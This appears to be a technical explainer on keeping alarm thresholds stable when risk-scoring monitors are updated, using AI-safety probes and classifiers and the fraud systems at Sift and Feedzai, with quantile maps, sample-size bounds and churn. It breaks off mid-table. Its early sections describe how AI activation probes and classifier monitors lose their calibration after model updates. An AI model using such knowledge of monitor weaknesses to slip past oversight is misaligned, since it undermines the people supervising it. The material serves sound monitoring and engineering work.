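# Normalising monitor scores so that alarm thresholds keep their meaning across versions

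## What a threshold promises and how a new version breaks it

A monitor scores inputs, outputs or actions for risk or abnormality. Banks run monitors over card payments, security teams over logins and network traffic, and AI companies over the requests that people send to language models. Usually, a scoring model gives each event a number, with higher numbers meaning more suspicious, and any event that scores at or above a threshold raises an alarm. The operator decides what an alarm does. It might hold a payment for an analyst, stop a language model's answer partway through, or send the request to a different model.

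Operators tend to choose a threshold once and leave it alone, even as engineers retrain the scoring model or replace the language model it monitors, or users start doing something new. A threshold of 0.9 may then flag five times as many events as before, or hardly any. Normalising the scores means transforming them onto a stable scale so that the same threshold keeps its effect. Deciding which effect to keep is difficult, because a threshold has several at once and a transform can usually preserve only some of them.

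### Monitors of AI systems

Text classifiers are the most portable kind of monitor. Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma, for instance, judge prompts and answers from the text alone. Duan (2026) notes in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that an operator can easily reuse such a classifier on another language model, but that the classifier has no access to the internals of either model.

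An activation probe does have that access, because it is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal states, the long lists of numbers that the model computes for every token (a word or piece of a word). The simplest probe multiplies each list by a fixed set of learned weights and averages the results over all the tokens to get the score. The language model computes the states anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built to catch prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, for help with cyberattacks. Its findings informed the probes that Google has since put into the public versions of Gemini.

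An operator can also have a second language model read the conversation, or the transcript of an AI agent's actions, under a prompt that describes what to look for. This is expensive, and Kramár and colleagues point out that it could double the cost of serving if the second model is about as capable as the one it monitors. Their prompted models return a verdict and no score, so there is no threshold to set, but an operator can instead ask for a number, say from 1 to 10, and set a threshold on that.

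Different kinds of monitor can also work together. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, a probe with two thresholds scores every prompt first. Prompts at or below the lower threshold pass, those at or above the upper one raise an alarm, and only those in between go to a language model. Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars are wide. The thresholds in such a system affect spending as well as alarms, because if an update pushes twice as many prompts into the middle band, the operator pays for twice as many language model calls.

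### What an operator can ask of a threshold

Suppose version A of a monitor scores 10,000 events, of which 50 are harmful and 9,950 benign. It raises 100 alarms, and 30 are correct. The usual measures of a threshold all follow from these counts.

The alert rate is the share of events that raise an alarm, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Prevalence is the share of events that are harmful, here 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. The true-positive rate (TPR), which many papers call recall, is the share of harmful events that raise an alarm, here 30 of 50, or 60%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign events that raise an alarm, here 70 of 9,950, or 0.70%. Precision is the share of alarms raised by harmful events, here 30 of 100, or 30%. Although the FPR is only 0.70%, 70 of the 100 alarms are false because benign events outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1.

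The pair of FPR and TPR at the threshold is the monitor's operating point. Together with prevalence it determines the alert rate:

alert rate = prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × FPR

With version A, harmful events that trigger an alarm make up 0.005 × 0.60 = 0.003 of all events, and benign events that trigger one make up 0.995 × 0.00704 = 0.007. These add up to the 1% alarm rate. Precision is the harmful part divided by that sum.

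Operators set thresholds to control different quantities, depending on their goals. *MUSE* (Correia, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026), which describes the scoring system at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, mentions two examples. Some banks tune a threshold to the number of cases their analysts can review in a day, which limits the alert rate, and some tune it to a regulator's cap on false positives. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) considers a deployer who wants a probe to flag 1% of benign prompts, which is an FPR target. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold to minimise a weighted sum of false alarms and misses, which fixes neither rate by itself. They gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

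The quantities also differ in what it takes to measure them. The alert rate needs only a count of alarms, with no labels. FPR needs a set of events known to be benign. Precision needs someone to check the alarms, which analysts often do as part of their job. TPR needs harmful events that the monitor may have missed, which nobody has looked at. The alert rate is the easiest to measure, which probably explains much of its appeal as the quantity to hold steady, even where the operator cares about something else.

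Researchers comparing monitors usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest, and the area under it equals the probability that a random harmful event scores above a random benign one, with ties counted as half. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is a fair way to compare rankings but a poor guide to performance at any one threshold. Suppose the 100 highest-scoring events of the 10,000 are all benign and the 50 harmful ones come directly after them. A random harmful event then outranks 9,850 of the 9,950 benign ones, for an AUROC of 0.99, but a threshold that raises 100 alarms catches no harmful events. Real monitors seldom rank events this way, but Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found monitors of AI agents with an AUROC above 0.93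 that still missed more than a fifth of the harmful cases at their locked thresholds.

### Three causes of change

The simplest case is a retrained monitor. The new version has learned from newer data, perhaps with a different architecture, and ordinary training does nothing to keep its scores distributed like the old ones. Correia and colleagues give the example of a threshold of 0.9 that captures the riskiest 1% of transactions in one version and either 5% or 0.1% in the next. On the 10,000 events above, 5% would mean 500 alarms, at least 450 of them false even if the new version caught every harmful event. At 0.1% there would be 10 alarms, so at least 40 of the 50 harmful events would raise no alarm. In both cases, the new version could still be much better than the old one at ranking events by risk.

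In the second case, the monitor stays the same but the AI model it reads is replaced. A monitor, threshold or transform is called frozen if the operator keeps it unchanged after an update. Activation probes are the most exposed because their weights were fitted to one model's internal states. Duan lists the routine changes that can alter those states under a frozen probe: storing the model's numbers at lower precision to save money, training it further on new examples, and attaching small add-on modules. A text classifier doesn't read internal states, but if it scores answers, a new model that writes differently will change its inputs.

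If an update adds the same amount to every score, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but more benign events cross the frozen threshold. Shire and Kim found a similar effect with real updates, where one probe's FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while its AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058.

Such replacements come quickly. Claude Fable, a language model from Anthropic, was first released in June 2026, and version 5.1 became generally available on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic announced the next version on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An outside company that had trained a monitor on the behaviour of 5.1 would have had about ten weeks before the successor arrived.

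Fable 5.2, part of the same release, has safeguards that block high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology, and an older model answers those requests instead. Anthropic said blocks fell by about 55% from 5.1, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). If that figure covers all requests, it is roughly a fall in the alert rate, but if it covers only legitimate requests, it is a fall in FPR, which is much better news. The drop alone also doesn't show whether the safeguards made fewer mistakes or missed more high-risk requests, or whether Anthropic deliberately loosened the rules or the drop was a side effect of the new model.

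The remaining cause is a change in traffic, which can happen without a new release of either model. If the number of harmful events among the 10,000 doubles from 50 to 100 while version A keeps its operating point, version A raises 60 correct alarms and about 70 false ones. This change in prevalence alone raises the alert rate from 1% to 1.3% and precision from 30% to 46%, while FPR and TPR stay the same. Traffic can also change in kind, and then the operating point changes too. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on very long ones, so a deployment's FPR and TPR can change when users begin to paste in whole documents, even if both models stay the same.

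These three causes seldom occur alone. A more capable language model attracts new uses, and a company may retrain its monitor for the same launch. If the alert rate jumps on release day, someone then has to work out which of the three caused the jump. The cleanest way is to hold two of them constant, for instance by running the old and new monitors on the same events.

### Mapping new scores onto old ones

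Most methods for stabilising a threshold use the cumulative distribution function (CDF) and its inverse. The CDF of a set of scores takes a score and returns the share of events that score no higher. If F is the CDF of a new version's scores and F(0.62) = 0.99, then 99% of events score 0.62 or less. The inverse takes a share and returns the corresponding score, called a quantile. If G is the CDF of the old version's scores and the old 99% quantile was 0.90, then G⁻¹(0.99) = 0.90.

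In practice nobody knows F or G exactly. An engineer estimates them from a reference set, meaning the events whose scores go into building the transform or setting the threshold. F(s) alone is already a usable score: it replaces the raw number by its percentile within the reference set, and is then a rank score. Going one step further gives the quantile map,

s → G⁻¹(F(s))

which first turns a new score into its rank among the new scores and then looks up the old score that held the same rank. With the figures above, a new score of 0.62 becomes 0.90. The operator's threshold of 0.90 now catches the events that the new version puts in its top 1%, just as it caught the old version's top 1% before. Sift's *Models in Disguise* (2017), from a company that sells fraud scores, gives this formula, and Correia and colleagues use the same construction with a reference distribution of their own choosing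 in the place of G.

Assume for now that both CDFs are continuous and strictly increasing. The mapping then preserves the old version's alert rate at every threshold. A mapped score reaches the threshold t exactly when F(s) ≥ G(t). Since F(s) is the event's rank among the new scores, the share of events with a rank of at least G(t) is 1 − G(t), which was the old version's alert rate at t. This argument doesn't require labels.

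The map also preserves the new version's ranking. A transform h is order-preserving, or strictly increasing, if a higher score always gets a higher transformed score. Doubling every score is an example, and so is taking the logarithm of positive scores. For any such h, a score s is at or above t exactly when h(s) is at or above h(t), so the same events raise an alarm at t on the raw scale and at h(t) on the transformed scale. The FPR and TPR therefore do not change, and neither do the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve and the area under it. Only the threshold label on each point of the curve changes. After the quantile map, the label 0.90 sits at the point on the new version's curve where the alert rate is 1%.

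The condition "strictly increasing" can fail, usually because of ties. If the old monitor gave a score of exactly zero to a third of all events, G⁻¹ is flat over that third of the ranks, and the map gives zero to many events that the new version scored differently. The ROC curve loses detail there, but this rarely matters, since few operators put a threshold among the least suspicious events. Ties at the top of the new scores matter more. Suppose a language model grades transcripts from 1 to 10, and 0.4% of them receive a 10 and 3% receive a 9 or a 10. No order-preserving transform can separate the transcripts that received a 9, so the operator can have an alert rate of 0.4% or 3%, but not the 1% that the old threshold delivered.

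### The same hundred alarms

Version B replaces version A on the same 10,000 events, and an engineer maps B's scores so that the old threshold again raises 100 alarms. Version B ranks events better than A, and 40 of its alarms are correct.

| | Version A | Version B, mapped |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 100 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 30 | 40 |
| False alarms | 70 | 60 |
| Alert rate | 1% | 1% |
| FPR | 0.70% | 0.60% |
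| TPR | 60% | 80% |
| Precision | 30% | 40% |

The alert rate stayed the same, and the other three rates improved. They had to improve because the ranking near the threshold did. With the number of alarms fixed at 100, each additional correct alarm replaces a false one.

A worse monitor could also have an alert rate of 1%. If only 10 of its 100 alarms were right, its TPR would be 20% and its precision 10%, but a dashboard that counts alarms would not show the decline. A fixed alert rate does limit FPR when harmful events are rare. With 50 harmful events and 100 alarms, FPR must be between 0.50%, if the monitor catches all 50, and 1.01%, if it catches none. TPR can be anything from 0 to 100%. Matching the alert rate therefore protects the analysts' workload and roughly protects benign users, but it does not limit the share of harmful events that get through.

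An operator who wants to keep a different quantity fixed can build the map from other events. If F and G come from benign events only, the map holds FPR fixed. Version B can then raise 70 false alarms instead of 60, so the effective threshold drops and the total rises to at least 110 alarms. That suits a company that has told its customers how often it will block legitimate requests, but it is a problem for a team that can read only 100 cases. With enough labelled harmful events, the operator could instead hold TPR at 60%, and version B would need at most 90 alarms.

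The date of the reference set matters as much as its composition. Under a frozen map, a doubling of harmful traffic still produces extra alarms, as it did for version A, but if an engineer keeps refitting the map to the latest traffic, the refitting brings the count back to 100 by dropping the lowest-scoring alarms, some of which may be for harmful events. A count that holds over all 10,000 events also need not hold for a single customer who sends 500 of them. Anyone assessing a scheme that claims to keep an alarm threshold stable across versions therefore needs to know which quantity the threshold is meant to hold constant, and over which events.

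## Sift: mapping a new fraud model onto the old model's scores

Sift scores online events, such as orders and new accounts, for fraud risk on a scale from 0 to 100, and its customers decide what to do with the scores. In an example from *Continuous ML Improvements @ Sift Scale* (Goldstein, 2022), a regional online shop blocks every order above 90 and has someone review those between 80 and 90. Some customers set up such rules in Sift's software. Others write them into their own systems, so Sift may not know where the thresholds are.

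In 2017 Sift explained why this worried its engineers. They chose new models mainly by AUROC, which ignores thresholds, so a new model could rank orders better and still double the number that some customer blocked. They considered four other options before choosing the quantile map.

### The options Sift rejected

Customers who complained about changes in volume tended to object to how sudden they were. One option was therefore to blend the two models and shift the weight from the old to the new over hours or days. Customers would still have had to reset their thresholds, possibly more than once if the transition was long, because no single threshold would have suited the whole period.

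Sift could also have versioned its models like an API and let customers stay on an old model until they were ready to switch. Every customer would then have had to do a small migration for each release, and those who put it off would have been using an outdated model against current fraud. Sift releases models often and thought its customers wanted a system that didn't need this upkeep.

Another option was to define the score as a percentile of recent traffic, so that 90 would mean "more suspicious than 90% of recent orders". The share of orders above a threshold then stays the same when the model changes, but it also stays the same when fraud increases. Sift added that fraud is rare, so the scores that matter might all fall in a narrow range near the top, and that existing customers would have had to convert their thresholds anyway.

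The last option was to turn scores into probabilities, so that 90% of the orders that score 90 are fraudulent. The usual techniques are Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function. Both need orders with known outcomes, and few orders score near a typical threshold. Checking the 90% figure to within about 5 points takes roughly 144 such orders with scores around 90. If one order in a thousand scores around 90, Sift would need 144,000 orders with known outcomes. Here too, customers would have had to reset their thresholds.

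Probabilities would have suited some customers, though. Goldstein notes that some customers expect the fraud risk at a given score to stay fixed, while others expect the share of orders blocked or the number sent to review to stay fixed. A quantile map can't guarantee a fixed fraud risk. Sift settled for the narrower goal that a change of model should not by itself change the distribution of scores. A change in traffic should still change the distribution, and a sudden change in traffic should change it suddenly.

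### Recording, shadowing and switching

Sift writes the transform as

score_B_public = InvCDF_A(CDF_B(score_B_raw))

where A is the old model and B the new one. An order thus keeps its rank among B's scores and reaches the customer with the score that held that rank under A.

While the old model, A, is live, Sift sorts its scores into buckets and keeps a running count for each. At 300,000 scores it stores the distribution with a timestamp and never updates it. Engineers then run the new model, B, in shadow mode, in which B scores live events but customers don't see the results. When B has produced enough scores, Sift stores that distribution too, computes the map from the two distributions and freezes it. The software checks whether a map exists. Customers receive A's scores until it does and B's mapped scores afterwards, according to Sift's patent on the method, *Systems and methods for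 calibrating a machine learning model* (Sadaghiani, Beppu and colleagues, 2019). The procedure never uses the customers' thresholds. Sift maps B's scores onto the customer's own old distribution, whereas Feedzai maps many clients' scores onto a shared one.

Sift first used the method in the spring of 2017, when it moved some important customers to custom-trained combinations of models. It reports that the mapped scores closely matched the old distribution, and it attributes some of the remaining difference to recording the scores over different periods. This is good evidence that alert rates stay stable. Sift also argued that customers must be better off, because they block the same share of orders using a model with a higher AUROC. That is true only if the new model ranks orders better near the customer's threshold, and AUROC can rise without any improvement there.

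### When fraud rises

Sift argues against percentiles with an example. A shop launches a product that fraudsters love because it is in demand, keeps its value and is easy to reship. Fraud rises from 0.95% of orders to 1.5%. The shop blocks every order that scores above the 99th percentile, which used to work well, but blocking 1% of orders is no longer enough.

The table illustrates this event with 10,000 orders, assuming that the model ranks every fraudulent order above every legitimate one and that the new frauds score like the old ones. The rolling percentile shown is the value after the new traffic has completely filled the shop's reference window.

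| | Before the launch | After, rolling percentile | After, frozen map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent orders | 95 | 150 | 150 |
| Orders blocked | 100 | 100 | 155 |
| Frauds blocked | 95 | 100 | 150 |
| Legitimate orders blocked | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Frauds missed | 0 | 50 | 0 |

With the frozen map, the alert rate rises from 1% to 1.55% because the raw score at the threshold hasn't changed. If the percentile is used instead, that raw score rises until only 100 orders lie above it. A less accurate model behaves similarly, as version A did when harmful traffic doubled.

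The rolling percentile adjusts gradually. With a ten-day window, most of the reference scores on the day after the launch still come from the old traffic, so the shop blocks nearly as many orders as under the frozen map. Over the following days, fraudulent orders make up more of the window, and the shop blocks less of the fraud.

A frozen map isn't always better, because the extra high scores may come from legitimate customers. A sale could bring in thousands of first-time buyers who order in a hurry and get high scores. The frozen map would block more of them than the percentile would. Neither method distinguishes a rise in fraud from a rise in unusual but honest behaviour.

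The frozen map has its own weakness if A's scores are all recorded before B starts running, as in the sequence Sift described in 2017. If the fraud rate changes between the two recordings, that change is built into the map as if it were a difference between the models. Suppose fraud made up 0.95% of orders while Sift recorded A and 1.5% while it recorded B. The map assigns A's old 99th-percentile score to the top 1% of B's scores, so the shop blocks 100 orders and misses 50 frauds, just as with the rolling percentile. When fraud falls back to 0.95%, the same map blocks only about 63 of the 95 frauds. Sadaghiani and colleagues prefer to give both models the same events, which removes this problem if the operator builds the map from that shared period.

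### Where the 300,000 scores come from

Sift can only estimate each distribution from a sample. Let F be the true CDF, F_n the one estimated from n scores, and c the largest gap between them that the company will tolerate anywhere on the scale. Because Sift doesn't know its customers' thresholds, the estimate has to be good at all of them at once. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality covers this case. Sift states it as

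P(sup |F_n(x) − F(x)| > c) ≤ exp(−2nc²)

where sup stands for the largest gap over all scores x. The inequality holds for any distribution, as long as the scores are independent draws from it. Sift chose c = 0.25 percentage points, since customers notice small changes among the few orders with high scores, and accepted a 2.5% chance of a larger gap. Setting the right-hand side equal to 0.025 and solving for n gives

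n = ln(1/0.025) / (2 × 0.0025²) = 3.689 / 0.0000125 ≈ 295,000

which Sift rounds to 300,000.

The 300,000 scores are slightly too few. *The Tight Constant in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality* (Massart, 1990) proves that exp(−2nc²) bounds the chance of a gap in one chosen direction. The absolute value in Sift's formula covers gaps in either direction, for which the bound is twice as large. Sift needs this two-sided bound because a customer can suffer from too many alarms or too few. Using it replaces ln(1/0.025) with ln(2/0.025) and raises the required number of scores to about 351,000. With 300,000, the guaranteed limit on the chance of failure is 4.7% instead of 2.5%.

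The map also combines two estimated distributions. If each is off by up to 0.25 percentage points, the mapped alert rate can be off by up to 0.5, which is a lot for a customer who blocks 1% of orders. In practice the error at that threshold should be far smaller, because with 300,000 independent scores, an estimated alert rate of 1% has a standard error of only 0.018 points. The inequality gives a looser bound because it covers every threshold, including those in the middle of the scale, where estimates vary most. A provider that knew its customer's threshold could estimate a 1% alert rate to within 0.1 points from about 40,000 scores. All of these numbers are somewhat optimistic, because fraud often comes in bursts and real orders therefore aren't quite independent.

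Sift says collecting this many scores is slow even for large customers, taking a month for each model at 10,000 orders a day. Customers can notice a small shift with less data, because they watch one threshold and don't have to check the whole scale, although Sift says they need just as much. If the alert rate rose from 1% to 1.25%, a shop with 10,000 orders would see about 125 alarms instead of 100, while chance alone usually moves the count by about 10. Sift's customers probably notice little because the actual error is well below the budget.

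### The same number of alarms for different people

Even with a perfect map, individual scores can change dramatically, as Sift acknowledges, and they must change for the new model to catch anything the old one missed. In the earlier example of 10,000 events, 50 of them harmful, version A raises 100 alarms, 30 of them correct, and the mapped version B raises 100 alarms, 40 of them correct. These totals don't show how many events trigger alarms in both versions.

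| | Fewest swaps | Most swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms in both versions | 90 | 20 |
| New alarms, harmful | 10 | 20 |
| New alarms, benign | 0 | 60 |
| Dropped alarms, harmful | 0 | 10 |
| Dropped alarms, benign | 10 | 70 |

In the first column, B drops ten false alarms and catches ten more frauds. In the second, B blocks orders from 60 honest customers whom A let through, and misses ten fraudsters whom A stopped. The alert rate, FPR, TPR and precision are identical in both columns.

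Researchers call such differences predictive churn. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) defines it as the share of examples on which two successive models make different predictions, and notes that a model with 90% accuracy and its successor with 91% may disagree on between 1% and 19% of cases. When alarms are rare, churn can be low even if most of the alarms change. In the table above, it is 0.2% in the first column and only 1.6% in the second, where 80 of the 100 alarms are new.

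Turnover on this scale occurs in practice. *From Prediction to Explainable Provider Behavior Profiles for Fraud, Waste, and Abuse* (2026) compares the lists that a system for ranking health-care providers for review would have produced in three successive quarters. The top 1% lists from consecutive quarters had Jaccard overlaps (the number of names on both lists divided by the number on either) of 13.5% and 14.0%. For lists of equal length, that means only about a quarter of the names recurred. The system rebuilt its lists each quarter with the data, model selection and calibration available by then, and some providers entered or left the eligible population, so the figures don't isolate the effect of retraining. They do show that most of the names on a list can change while its relative size stays constant.

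Together, swaps inside a group can also change its alert rate. Goldstein describes a multinational shop that blocks 0.5% of its American orders and 0.7% of its German ones, using separate thresholds. A map built from the shop's combined traffic fixes the share of all orders above each threshold, but if the new model scores German orders as riskier than the old one did, the German block rate rises.

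### FICO's attempt to limit the swaps

A quantile map can't reduce swaps, because it keeps the new model's ranking. Reducing them requires intervening during training. *Rank Distillation*, a paper from FICO, describes a method for doing this. FICO is best known for American credit scores but also sells fraud detection, and its customers often combine a score threshold with other conditions. For example, a bank might block withdrawals of $200 or more at foreign cash machines when the score is at least 800. If a retrained model gives the same behaviour a 600, the rule no longer blocks the withdrawal, however good the model is overall.

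Many models fit the training data about equally well, and FICO wants the one that disturbs such rules least. It therefore trains the new model to predict which transactions are fraudulent, as usual, but adds a penalty for departing far from the old model's scores. In machine learning terms, the old model is the teacher and the new one is the student.

As evidence, FICO compares the number of "chip fallback" transactions in the top 1% of cases under three models. In these transactions, the card has a chip but the terminal reads the magnetic stripe. A conventionally retrained model put 150% more of them in the top 1% than the old model had, while the one trained with rank distillation put in 5% more. FICO is describing its own product, and it doesn't state the size of the data set or how often the result recurred. A stable count of chip fallbacks also doesn't prove that the top 1% contained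 the same transactions. FICO argues that the conventional model would have led to more false positives, but gives no figures, and the conventional model performs slightly better in its chart of detection performance. If fraud through chip fallback had increased, the 150% increase might have been partly an improvement.

*Churn Reduction via Distillation* (Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2021) offers better support for the general idea. These Google researchers trained new models on a mixture of the true label, with weight λ, and the old model's prediction, with weight 1 − λ. They showed that this amounts to minimising the new model's error under an explicit limit on churn, where a smaller λ means a tighter limit. The method outperformed several earlier methods of reducing churn in their experiments on a wide range of data sets and architectures.

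Distillation also keeps some of the old model's errors by design, because the ideal solution is λ times the true probability plus (1 − λ) times the old model's prediction. If the old model gave a type of order a 20% chance of fraud when the true chance is 90%, then with λ = 0.5 the new model aims for 55%. For training, Jiang and colleagues measure churn by how far the predicted probabilities move, not by how many cases cross a threshold. An operator who needs a fixed alert rate would still have to map the distilled model's scores afterwards.

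### Checking for shifts before a release

Because collecting scores takes so long, Sift used the map only for large changes, such as moving a customer to a new type of model. For routine retraining, it looked for customers whose alert rates would change, using a check described in *Does Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?* (Dadok, 2018). Sift takes samples of scores from the old and new models and compares the share above each whole number from 0 to 100, since a customer's threshold could be at any of them. It uses the relative change because an increase of one percentage point gives a review team 5% more work if alerts rise from 20% to 21% of traffic, but triples the work if they rise from 0.5% to 1.5%.

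Sift then computes a confidence interval for each change and flags the thresholds where the whole interval falls outside a tolerated range. This avoids false warnings, but the check can miss large changes for small customers. Suppose Sift has 2,000 scores from each model, and the number above the threshold goes from 10 to 30. The usual 95% interval for the increase runs from about 47% to 510%. With a tolerance of 50%, Sift would give no warning even though the number tripled.

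Dadok's samples come from different events, which adds noise. A second Sift patent, *Systems and methods detecting and mitigating anomalous shifts* (Sadaghiani, Gu and colleagues, 2019), recommends scoring the same users with both models to get narrower intervals. When the check finds a large shift, Sift can remap the scores after all, or warn the customer and supply a table of new thresholds. Sift can also delay the release until the customer has prepared, or block it if the shift is unlike those of earlier models.

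### Percentiles as a second score

In its spring 2023 release, Sift (2023) added percentile scores, which it had rejected six years earlier, alongside the existing score. A customer can now act on the top 2% of scores instead of on all scores above 85. On its help page, Sift offers percentiles over the last 1, 5, 7 or 10 days and warns of the same problem it described in 2017. If an attack moves the 95th percentile from a score of 80 to 82, a customer who blocks the top 5% starts to approve orders that score 81, so fraud gets through while the block rate stays at 5%. If fraud declines and the 95th percentile falls to 78, the customer blocks orders that score 79, which a fixed threshold of 80 would have allowed.

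Sift suggests that during an attack, teams concerned with losses may prefer the raw score, and those concerned with keeping customers may prefer percentiles. When fraud declines, the preferences reverse. Sift generally advises using both, with a fallback rule that blocks orders with a high raw score that the percentile rule would let through during an attack. The block rate can then exceed 5% when many orders score very high. Because the fallback uses a fixed raw-score threshold, a new model can shift its effect unless Sift maps the scores or the customer resets the threshold. The percentile rule adapts on its own once the window has filled with the new model's scores, or sooner if Sift rescores the events already in it.

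## Feedzai: one score distribution for many banks

Feedzai sells fraud scores to banks and other financial institutions. Like Sift, it lets its clients set the thresholds, which they often keep in their own systems. Unlike the shops in Sift's examples, Feedzai's clients share models, so retraining one model can change the scores at dozens of banks at once. Correia and colleagues, who all work at Feedzai, say that agreeing new thresholds with every client takes so much work that providers leave outdated models in service.

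Feedzai's system, MUSE, processed over 55 billion events in the twelve months before the paper appeared. A bank requests a type of score, such as a card fraud score, without naming a model, so Feedzai can change the model without the bank having to do anything. MUSE also gives every bank's scores the same fixed distribution. If that works, a threshold of 0.9 flags the same share of events at every bank and under every version.

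### From several models to one score

Most scores in MUSE come from an ensemble, meaning several models whose outputs the system combines. The first step undoes a side effect of how engineers train these models. Because fraud is so rare, they often keep all the frauds in the training data but only a fraction β of the legitimate events, which makes fraud look more common than it is. Suppose 1 in 1,000 payments of some type is fraudulent. With β = 2%, only about 20 of the 999 legitimate payments remain for each fraud, and the model learns a fraud probability of about 4.8%. MUSE corrects a score s with the formula

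corrected score = βs / (1 − (1 − β)s)

which turns 4.8% back into 0.1%. In terms of odds, the formula simply multiplies by β.

MUSE skips this step for a single model, because the step preserves the ranking and the later quantile map would cancel its effect. An ensemble needs the step because β differs between models. In one of Feedzai's ensembles, two models kept about 18% of legitimate events and the third about 2%. A score of 0.9 from the third model is therefore equivalent to a score of 0.5 from either of the others, since both correct to 0.153. Averaging the raw scores would give the third model far too much influence.

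Correia and colleagues checked the correction on live data from one client. The ensemble's expected calibration error, roughly the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of fraud, fell from 4.25 percentage points to 0.39. The corrected scores may still be poor probabilities, though. In *How we built it*, an engineer at the payments company Stripe puts fraud at around 1 in 1,000 payments. If Feedzai's client had a similar rate, an average gap of 0.39 points would be about four times the fraud rate. The formula corrects only for undersampling, so each model's other distortions remain.

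MUSE then combines the corrected scores, usually as a weighted average. Feedzai can change the weights for one client without retraining anything, but this changes the distribution of the combined score.

The last step is the quantile map. MUSE stores a list of quantiles of the client's combined scores and the matching quantiles of the reference distribution. For a combined score s, it finds the two neighbouring client quantiles q₁ and q₂ with s between them, takes the matching reference quantiles r₁ and r₂, and draws a straight line between the two points:

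mapped score = r₁ + (s − q₁) × (r₂ − r₁) / (q₂ − q₁)

Take a payment that scores 0.5 under two models, one with β = 18% and one with β = 2%. The corrected scores are 0.153 and 0.020, and their plain average is 0.086. Suppose the client's 99% quantile is 0.08 and its 99.5% quantile is 0.10, and the reference distribution has 0.70 and 0.80 at those two ranks. The bank then receives

0.70 + (0.086 − 0.08) × (0.80 − 0.70) / (0.10 − 0.08) = 0.73

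The bank's alert rate is 1% at a threshold of 0.70 and 0.5% at 0.80. For thresholds in between, the rate stays between 0.5% and 1%, but its exact value depends on how well the straight line fits the real scores. Feedzai therefore needs closely spaced quantiles near the top of the score range, where banks put their thresholds.

Feedzai chooses the reference distribution. Correia and colleagues recommend one with most events near 0 and a long tail towards 1, which spreads out the thresholds for the alert rates that banks typically use, between 0.1% and 1%. If a bank already has thresholds from another system, Feedzai can copy that system's distribution instead, which amounts to Sift's method. Clients usually share the same reference, but each has its own quantiles, because the same ensemble produces different scores on different banks' traffic.

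### How many events a map needs

Feedzai's rule applies to one alert rate at a time and measures the error relative to that rate, whereas Sift wanted its estimate to be accurate at every threshold simultaneously.

Suppose a bank wants an alert rate a, and Feedzai fits the map on n of its scores. The bank's threshold then corresponds to the sample score that a share a of the sample exceeds. The share of all the bank's future events below that score will be close to 1 − a, but it varies with the luck of the sample. It depends only on ranks, so it varies in the same way whatever the scores look like: it follows a Beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, here with a mean of about 1 − a and a variance of about a(1 − a)/n. For large n the curve is nearly normal, and in 95% of samples the share lies within z = 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. If the bank tolerates a relative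 error d, meaning an absolute error of d × a, the sample is just large enough when

d × a = z × √(a(1 − a)/n)

and solving for n gives

n = z²(1 − a) / (d²a)

With a 10% error, a 1% alert rate needs 3.84 × 0.99 / (0.01 × 0.01), or about 38,000 events. An alert rate of 0.1% needs about 384,000. In both cases roughly 384 of the events score above the threshold, because n × a is close to z²/d² when a is small. Instead of using the formula, an engineer can therefore wait until about 400 events have scored above the threshold. Accepting a 20% error cuts the number of events needed to a quarter.

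Sift needed about 351,000 scores to keep the error within 0.25 percentage points, while Feedzai's rule needs about 6,000 to allow the same error at a 1% alert rate. At an alert rate of 0.1%, however, an error of 0.25 points could more than triple the number of alarms, so a bank that flags so few events needs Feedzai's relative rule. Feedzai also has to estimate only one distribution, because it chose the reference distribution and knows it exactly, whereas Sift had to estimate the distributions of both the old and the new scores.

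Feedzai still has to guess the alert rate to use the rule, since it doesn't know its clients' thresholds. To cover the whole range from 0.1% to 1%, it would have to collect the 384,000 events. The 95% also applies to each threshold separately, so among dozens of banks, a few banks should expect errors above 10%. The rule also doesn't cover what happens after fitting, when daily alarm counts fluctuate by chance and traffic can change, however large the sample.

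### Clients without data

A new client has no scores to fit, but wants fraud detection from its first transaction. Feedzai starts such clients on a default map built from the data on which it trained the ensemble's models. It computes the ensemble's scores on those data and fits a smooth curve with two humps, one for legitimate events and one for fraud:

f(s) = (1 − w) × Beta₀(s) + w × Beta₁(s)

Here w is the share of fraud in the training data, and Beta₀ and Beta₁ are two Beta distributions with different shapes. Beta distributions suit scores because they cover exactly the range from 0 to 1, and the smooth curve gives quantiles even where the training data contain few scores. Feedzai searches for shapes that reproduce the first four moments of the training scores (the averages of s, s², s³ and s⁴). It runs the search several times and keeps the curve closest to the actual distribution.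 Feedzai then uses the quantiles of this curve in place of the client's until the client has enough traffic of its own.

The method's weak point is its assumption that a new client's traffic resembles the training data. Correia and colleagues tested this assumption on a client that used the default map for 15 days, during which an ensemble of eight models scored over a million transactions worth $176 million. They sorted the mapped scores into ten equal bins and compared each bin's share of events with the reference distribution.

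| Score bin | Error, default map | Error, client's own map |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | not quoted | −1.5% |
| 0.6–0.7 | not quoted | 11% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 207% | 7.1% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 1691% | not quoted |

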